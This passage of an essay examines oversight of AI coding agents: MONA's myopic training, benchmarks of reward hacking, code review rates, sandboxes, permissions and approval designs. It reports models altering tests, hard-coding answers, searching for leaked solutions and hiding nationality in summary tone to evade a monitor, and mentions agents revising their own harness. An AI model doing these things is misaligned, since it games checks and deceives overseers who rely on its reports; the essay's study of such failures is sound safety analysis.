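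The researchers designed the task so that this trick would be rewarded, and it had only two steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence for how the trick arises, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

### When the overseer checks the results

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using observed results. Farquhar and colleagues used invented loan applications to test what happens when the overseer does use them. A model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

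With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions reflected that tone. With MONA, its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality had little effect on them.

The researchers then replaced the overseer's opinion with a seemingly more rigorous test. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The hidden signals came back even though the model was still optimizing one step at a time, because slanting the summary now swayed the copy's decision and so raised the approval for that step.

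The same change would cause a problem in the phone number example. If the overseer rated the tests by having another model write code and counting how many tests that code passed, the trivial tests would probably get 1.0 and the thorough ones about 0.5. This would reward the behavior MONA is meant to discourage, even though running the code seems more objective than forecasting.

In a discussion of *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, recommended an intermediate approach, in which the overseer of a computer-using agent sees the immediate consequence of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this should be safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. For code, the equivalent might be an error message. But a script can also immediately empty a database, so the overseer would want it to run in a sandbox first.

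### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step. After writing proper tests, a model can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Some of their models did this, although the penalty for long code discouraged it. They argue that people can detect a one-step trick more easily, if each step is small enough to judge and too small to do serious damage.

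Code makes this condition hard to meet. A script that the model writes in one go counts as one step, but it can contain hundreds of actions that run without further approval. An overseer who rates the script has to predict their combined effect. Splitting the work into single commands makes each prediction easier but requires many more predictions, and a single command can still delete a database table.

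MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The usual example is a move that AlphaGo, a Go program, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with them would have trained the program not to play it. Trusting the result was safe in this case because Go has exact rules for winning. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose results people can't evaluate reliably, and they advised against using it on the models of early 2025.

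Byrnes agrees that the method stops training from reinforcing harmful actions that nobody notices, but he thinks it could make an AI miss far more than a few brilliant ideas. He suspects that very advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. One reason is that an auditor lacks the context the AI has built up. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier how it treats its steel. That might be an excellent question, but the auditor might have to redo much of the design work to recognize that it is better than a thousand similar ones.

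Another reason is that actions taken to get information are hard to audit. An AI may say it is unsure about laser safety rules and ask to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, and the training rewards requests that sound sensible, whether or not they help. Programmers debugging a system take such actions routinely, restarting one server or changing one setting to see what happens, often on a hunch they would struggle to justify.

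Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial answer. They prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over afterwards, MONA does at least as well as the expert. So short-sighted optimization doesn't by itself make a model incompetent. But the proof assumes that auditors can forecast the expert's reward exactly, and Byrnes argues that they can't.

Somebody also has to forecast long-term effects whichever method trainers use, since they can't wait a century to score one action. This is a good reply for policy decisions, but it is weaker for code, where a test suite can return a result in minutes and trainers have little reason to use a forecast instead.

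Byrnes limits his criticism to the kind of advanced AI he expects, which learns by planning with a model of the world, and says it may not apply to language models. He allows that existing systems might lose nothing, or even benefit. He also worries that an AI that thinks hard within each step could still develop long-term goals, because expectations about the future help it predict what an auditor will approve.

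There has been little follow-up work. In the same online discussion, Shah wrote that the core team had moved on to other things. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA as a possible remedy. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to one of the original experiments, a game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the original data, the agent cheated this way in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA with a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with small models that had learned to tell good moves from bad ones. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and an agent that fails at nearly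 everything has little chance to cheat. The result is compatible with Byrnes's worry but is too small to give it much support.

*ExecCritic* (2026) is closer to everyday coding. It trains one agent to write tests and another to repair code. Each agent has its own reward function, so the test writer doesn't have to be rewarded for easy tests when the repair agent succeeds. But the test writer's reward still comes from running its tests, so this is a different form of outcome-based training.

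### Passing the tests without doing the task

Shah also wrote in early 2025 that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet. Later measurements of coding models make that harder to maintain.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed existing tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, if the instructions implied that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a similar set of short puzzles. Some models cheated mostly by altering the tests, while others also wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

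Small changes had large effects on how often the models cheated. On another set of puzzles, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On another set of software projects, giving it an explicit way to ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Many of the models stopped cheating when they had a clear alternative, so they evidently weren't trying to pass by any means available.

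In larger projects, tests can leave more of the task unchecked. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

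Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference as reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an honest programmer who builds and tests each part separately can also end up with parts that don't work together. But one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, with some exceptions among Claude models. Both findings can be right, because a more capable model is better at passing hidden tests honestly but also better at finding a way to cheat when a task can't be done honestly.

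In November 2026 Gui reported that nearly all the recent coding models in a test had searched for an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui had removed the answers from the sandbox and cut off its network connection, so there was nothing to find. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that had accidentally contained the answers. That is plausible, since training would have rewarded every search that succeeded, but Gui didn't train any models to check. Some of the behaviour Gui counted, such as listing the installed software, is also something an honest engineer might do.

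*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* maintains that a test suite can't be gamed if the tests are well written. That condition is hard to meet. *CodeMidas* cites research in which SWE-bench, a popular set of coding tasks, accepted incorrect fixes. Tests can also reject good work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites an audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, to be broken, including some with incomplete or misleading instructions. A model trained on such tasks gets no reward for following the instructions correctly, and may get full reward for guessing what the tests check for.

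Trainers should write better tests, which would narrow these gaps, but training would still select for the result of the test run. A model that alters a test to get a pass has changed its surroundings to produce a result, even though it only edited text. Gui's sandbox confined the searches that went beyond the project's files. On a developer's own computer, the same commands could reach other projects and stored passwords.

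## Can writing code be kept apart from running it?

Lehman's E-programs are a problem for the bounded-domain claim, but he also gave one of the best arguments for it. In *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, he claimed that programmers can keep dividing any large program until every part could be an S-program, which a specification defines completely. One person can then write each part and another can check it, without either knowing what the whole system is for.

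The test at the heart of the clean-up script makes a good example:

```python
def is_stale(last_login, today):
    """Return True if last_login is more than 730 days before today."""
    return (today - last_login).days > 730
```

The sentence in triple quotes is the specification, and the last line computes the result. An AI can write this function without being told that the dates belong to customers or that anybody will lose an account. The function only has to return the correct True or False for each pair of dates. As with MONA, nobody has to judge the work by its later consequences. An AI that received only requests like this one would work in a domain about as bounded as chess.

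But somebody had to choose the 730 days, the `last_login` column and what happens to an account when `is_stale` returns True. Suppose one version of the system deletes stale accounts at once, while another emails the customer and deletes the account only if there is no reply within 30 days. Programmers can divide either version into fully specified parts, and both can use `is_stale` unchanged. If the phone app fails to update the login dates, the first version deletes active customers' accounts and the second sends those customers a puzzling email. Every part meets its specification in both systems, so deciding which system is better requires a forecast of what will happen to the customers, which checking the parts can't provide.

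In Lehman and Ramil's account, programmers make such forecasts when they validate their work. Programming proceeds in steps, each of which turns a specification into a more detailed model that serves as the specification for the next step. Programmers verify that each model satisfies its specification, and they validate it by asking whether it is still likely to lead to a product that serves its purpose. A programmer can verify `is_stale` by comparing a line of code with a sentence, but validating it requires knowledge of the shop. A coding agent asked to "clean up our old accounts" has to do both, because it must invent the parts before it can write them.

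Lehman and Ramil add that a step can introduce properties that the specification doesn't exclude but the users wouldn't accept. A version of `is_stale` that also sent every date to an outside server would still return the right answers. One could add "and do nothing else" to the specification, but the surest way to enforce this is to run the function somewhere without a network connection. Even a perfectly divided program therefore benefits from limits on how its parts run.

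### Handing the code to somebody else

The simplest limit is to let the AI write files but have others run them. The AI then can't see what its code does and respond. It can't restart a server to find out what happens, or try a second script because the first one failed. A mistake also does no harm until somebody runs the program.

Everything in the text still gets through, including instructions for situations the AI won't observe. A script can check whether a server is busy and respond accordingly, so its author can plan responses to events in advance. In Veedrac's story, the script even called the model again for more instructions.

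The value of this separation depends on how carefully someone reads the code before it runs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

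Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and nearly all the extra work went into approvals without comment.

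Reviewers did check the AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones as the others, and wrote about 9% more comments on them. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations with AI projects, found that people reviewed pull requests that used AI less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had also fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and 46% for the rest. Both studies suggest that people are reading all code less closely.

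At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change has fallen slightly so far. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, though the company was unusually well placed to benefit from AI.

Reversion rates, though, don't capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. Engineers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and expect the old code to help. The clean-up script's flaw took two years to appear, and reverting the commit that removed the `phone` column wouldn't bring back the numbers. Engineers may also fix a fault with another change instead of a revert. And a steady reversion rate means more faults when the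 number of changes grows. A company that reverts 2% of its changes reverts 20 a month when it makes 1,000 and 62 when it makes 3,100. Automated reviewers may also have caught mistakes that people would have missed, but the study can't show how often.

### Running it in a sandbox

A sandbox lets the AI run its code where mistakes do little harm. If the clean-up script deletes all 200 invented accounts, the programmer can make 200 more. The AI also gets error messages that help it correct the code.

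A sandbox keeps trial runs away from production, but it doesn't keep the AI's finished code away, because the code is tested so that it can be used outside the sandbox. If anything, the trial runs make the code better at its purpose, good or bad. They also can't show effects that depend on facts missing from the sandbox, such as the fact that a phone app doesn't update login dates. A badly configured sandbox can even let code reach production during the trial.

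### Approving a list of changes

A person who approves a Terraform plan sees a computed list of changes, which can be easier to understand than the code. Someone who has never heard of `storage_encrypted` can still understand "1 to destroy". Approval can therefore stop code that would do something its author didn't expect, as long as the approver reads the list and nothing important changes before Terraform applies it.

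Few programs come with such a list. Terraform can produce one because its configuration only describes resources of known types. A Python script can do almost anything, and no tool can work out every program's effects in advance. But a programmer can write a preview for a particular script. The clean-up script could begin by counting the accounts it is about to delete:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM accounts
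WHERE last_login < now() - interval '2 years';
```

Suppose the count is normally about 300 a night and jumps to 41,000 two years after the phone app launches. Anyone who had to approve that number would probably investigate first. But if customers had switched to the app gradually, the count might rise only to 340, and the same person would probably approve it. The count doesn't show that 40 of those customers used their accounts yesterday, or what happens after the deletion, such as customers leaving for a competitor. The job also runs at two in the morning, so the company would have to find somebody to read the count then or let the script wait until the office opens.

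### Narrow permissions

Permissions work even if nobody reads the code or predicts what it will do. If the script has a read-only password, it can't delete an account, however it is written and whether its author was careless, malicious or an AI. The Market Access Rule applies the same idea by requiring brokers to block orders above a preset limit, whatever program sent them.

A useful program needs some power, and permissions can't distinguish good uses of that power from bad ones. The clean-up script needs permission to delete accounts, and the same permission lets it delete the wrong customers' accounts. A nightly limit on deletions would help. If the script wrongly lists 60,000 customers for deletion but may delete only 500 accounts a night, it needs at least 120 nights to delete them all. In that time, somebody will probably answer a complaint and discover the cause.

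Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. A program that can read customer records and send email can send the records to a stranger. Even permission to write a single file can give a program a lot of power if other programs act on that file, as CrowdStrike's sensors did with Channel File 291. To decide whether a permission is narrow, an engineer has to know what happens to whatever the program can change.

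### Actions that are programs

A reviewer needs time to check code after it is written and before it runs. Many AI agents now leave almost no time for this, because they act by writing programs that the computer runs straight away.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, introduced a general version of this design, called CodeAct. Earlier agents usually acted by writing one request at a time, in plain text or in JSON, a standard layout for structured data. Suppose an agent has to switch off idle servers at a company that has 40 of them. It would request the list, then request the workload of each server, and then send a separate request to stop each idle one. With CodeAct, the agent can write this instead:

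```python
for server in list_servers():
    if average_load(server, days=30) < 0.01:
        stop(server)
```

The first line loops over the servers, the second checks whether a server's average load over 30 days was below 1%, and the third stops the server if it was. A Python interpreter runs the program as soon as the model has written it and returns the output or an error message. The model reads the result and writes its next program.

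Wang and colleagues tested the three formats on 17 language models. When each action needed only one tool, most models did about as well with code as with text or JSON, or better. The differences were larger on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of these tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also took 5.5 turns on average with code, about two fewer than with the other formats. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, counting ties, although the weakest models failed at nearly everything in any format.

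The models are old, but the reason for the advantage still applies. Code can store results, branch on conditions and repeat an operation, so one action can do the work of many. Combining steps this way also removes chances to intervene between them. Suppose one of the idle servers is the backup for the payment system, and stopping it produces a warning. An agent that stops servers one at a time can read the warning and restart that server before it stops the next. An agent that runs a loop sees the warning only after the loop has stopped all the other servers.

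CodeAct makes it hard to argue that an AI that writes code is only producing text. The program in the example may exist for less than a second before it runs, and nobody may keep a copy. The AI wrote it to stop servers, as a person might type a command to stop one.

In *Code as Agent Harness*, a long survey of this kind of work, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude that code is "no longer only a target output" of AI models. They use "harness" to mean the software that connects a model to tools, memory, sandboxes and permissions. They describe code as the medium through which an agent reasons, acts and tracks its surroundings. Their examples of acting include programs that control robots, operate a computer through its screen and call other software.

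Fu and colleagues distinguish programs that calculate from programs that act. If a model writes a program to do arithmetic, the interpreter can often check the result directly. But an action takes place in changing surroundings that the agent sees only in part. A robot might reach for an object that is too far away without the program reporting an error. An agent can therefore read all of its program's output and still be wrong about what the program did.

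The survey's remedy is a controlled loop in which an agent plans a change, executes it in a sandbox with set permissions and verifies the result. Depending on the outcome, the system accepts the change, revises it or refers it to a person. According to The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*, Fu and colleagues warn that the loop can create false confidence, because tests may be incomplete and simulators may hide physical risks. They suggest that every accepted action should come with a record of the tests that ran, the areas they didn't cover and the remaining risks. A reviewer would still have to read the record, but it would show them where to look.

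The harness is also made of code, which makes writing code even harder to separate from running it. The Decoder describes research systems that generate their own filters for unauthorised actions, and others that revise parts of the harness to improve their results. A good filter makes an agent safer, but if a developer also let the agent edit the file that sets its permissions, editing that file would change what the agent can do.

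### One approval or many

Developers can put a person back into this process in at least two places: before the program starts, or at particular calls within it.

Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, Agent Framework, supports the CodeAct design and uses one approval for the whole program. In the server example, a person would see the three lines and allow or refuse them. The lines contain the rule for choosing servers but not the servers' names, so the person can't tell whether the program will stop two servers or 39. Microsoft advises developers to keep an operation out of such programs if it needs its own approval or if its side effects should stay individually visible. The agent then has to request that operation directly, one call at a time.

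The program runs in a sandbox, but Microsoft notes that the tools it calls run outside it, in the application that hosts the agent. In the example, the loop is isolated, but `stop` shuts down a real server. For sensitive work, Microsoft therefore recommends narrow tools that someone has reviewed.

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a system that can stop a program halfway and ask about a single call. The model writes a program in JavaScript, which runs in a sandbox with outside connections blocked by default. It can reach other services only through connectors, pieces of software that hold the passwords and make the requests on its behalf. Developers decide which of a connector's operations need approval. Suppose a shop's agent writes this program to deal with a complaint:

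```js
async () => {
  const invoice = await billing.find_invoice("1042");
  await mail.send(invoice.customer, "Your refund is on its way.");
  await billing.refund(invoice.id);
}
```

The second line looks up the invoice, the third emails the customer and the fourth pays the refund. If only refunds need approval, the system looks up the invoice, sends the email and stops at the fourth line. A person then sees the operation and the invoice number.

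If the person approves, the system restarts the program from the beginning. It reuses the recorded results of the earlier calls, so the customer doesn't get a second email, and then it pays the refund. The record is similar to the unique keys that prevented a restarted job from paying a supplier twice. Reusing results works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order each time. If the calls differ, the system ends the run with an error.

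Suppose the person refuses the refund because the shop has already refunded this invoice. The program ends and no money moves, but the customer still has an email promising a refund. If the model had put the refund before the email, the refusal would have prevented both, so the order in which the model wrote the two lines determined what the person could prevent by refusing.

Cloudflare provides rollback as a separate operation. It goes backwards through the completed calls and runs a reversing operation for each call whose connector provides one. The other calls stay in effect, and a failed reversal doesn't stop the remaining attempts. The system marks the run as rolled back if it has reversed at least one call, even if others remain in effect. Cloudflare describes this as compensation, which for an email connector can at best mean sending an apology, and contrasts it with a database transaction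 like the one that protects the clean-up script from a power cut.

Neither approving a whole program nor approving each call is clearly better. Someone who approves a whole program can see the overall plan but not the values it will produce when it runs, while someone who approves single calls sees the exact server or invoice but may miss their combined effect. A person who gets 39 requests to stop idle servers might reasonably approve each one and so switch off every backup machine the company has. That person is probably also reading less carefully after the tenth request.

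### Putting the model inside a fixed program

Another approach is to let an ordinary program decide what happens next and call the model only when something needs judgement. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as an alternative to agents in which the model chooses each tool and decides when the task is finished.

One of their examples is a task to fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. A model in charge of the task might fetch one page twice, forget another or stop early. A short program can't make those mistakes:

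```python
summaries = []
for page in pages:
    summaries.append(ask_model("Summarize this page:", fetch(page)))
report = ask_model("Write a report from these:", summaries)
```

The loop fetches every page exactly once and calls the model for each summary. The last line calls it again for the report.

Qi and colleagues argue that a better model can't give the same guarantee as a program, because small chances of error add up over a long task, as they do when a model predicts a program's execution line by line. This somewhat overstates the problem, since a model can often correct a mistake it detects. But some rules have to hold every time, such as running a check before changing a database, and it makes sense to put those in a program instead of a prompt.

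They tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks done by operating a computer through its screen. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, their agent succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The public leaderboard listed the same model at 72.1% and the best other system at 80.4%, both with up to 100 steps. Those figures came from other teams' systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed program, but an agent with this design can evidently still be useful.

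The page-summarizing program closely resembles Lehman's division, with the model as one of the parts. A person chose the parts and their order with the whole task in mind, and the model only writes the summaries and the report. If all AI programming worked like this, the bounded-domain claim would be much easier to defend.

However, Qi and colleagues were trying to make agents reliable, and they leave the model far more freedom than this example suggests. The model may use any tool the task calls for at each step, so a step meant for summarizing could also send email if the model has an email tool. The program can branch on the model's choice of the next stage. The model can also propose new functions, which become a lasting part of the program once they pass its tests, so the model writes some of the control flow that was supposed to come from outside it. Qi and colleagues also accept that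 it may be better to leave the model in charge of exploratory work with no known structure.

A developer who cared more about containment could combine the fixed program with narrow permissions. The summarizing step would get the text of one page and no tools, and return only a summary. The model then couldn't run anything itself, but the program would still act on its answers. Suppose the clean-up job used such a model to check whether each account looked abandoned, and deleted the account if the answer was yes. A one-word answer from the model would then be enough to delete a customer's account.
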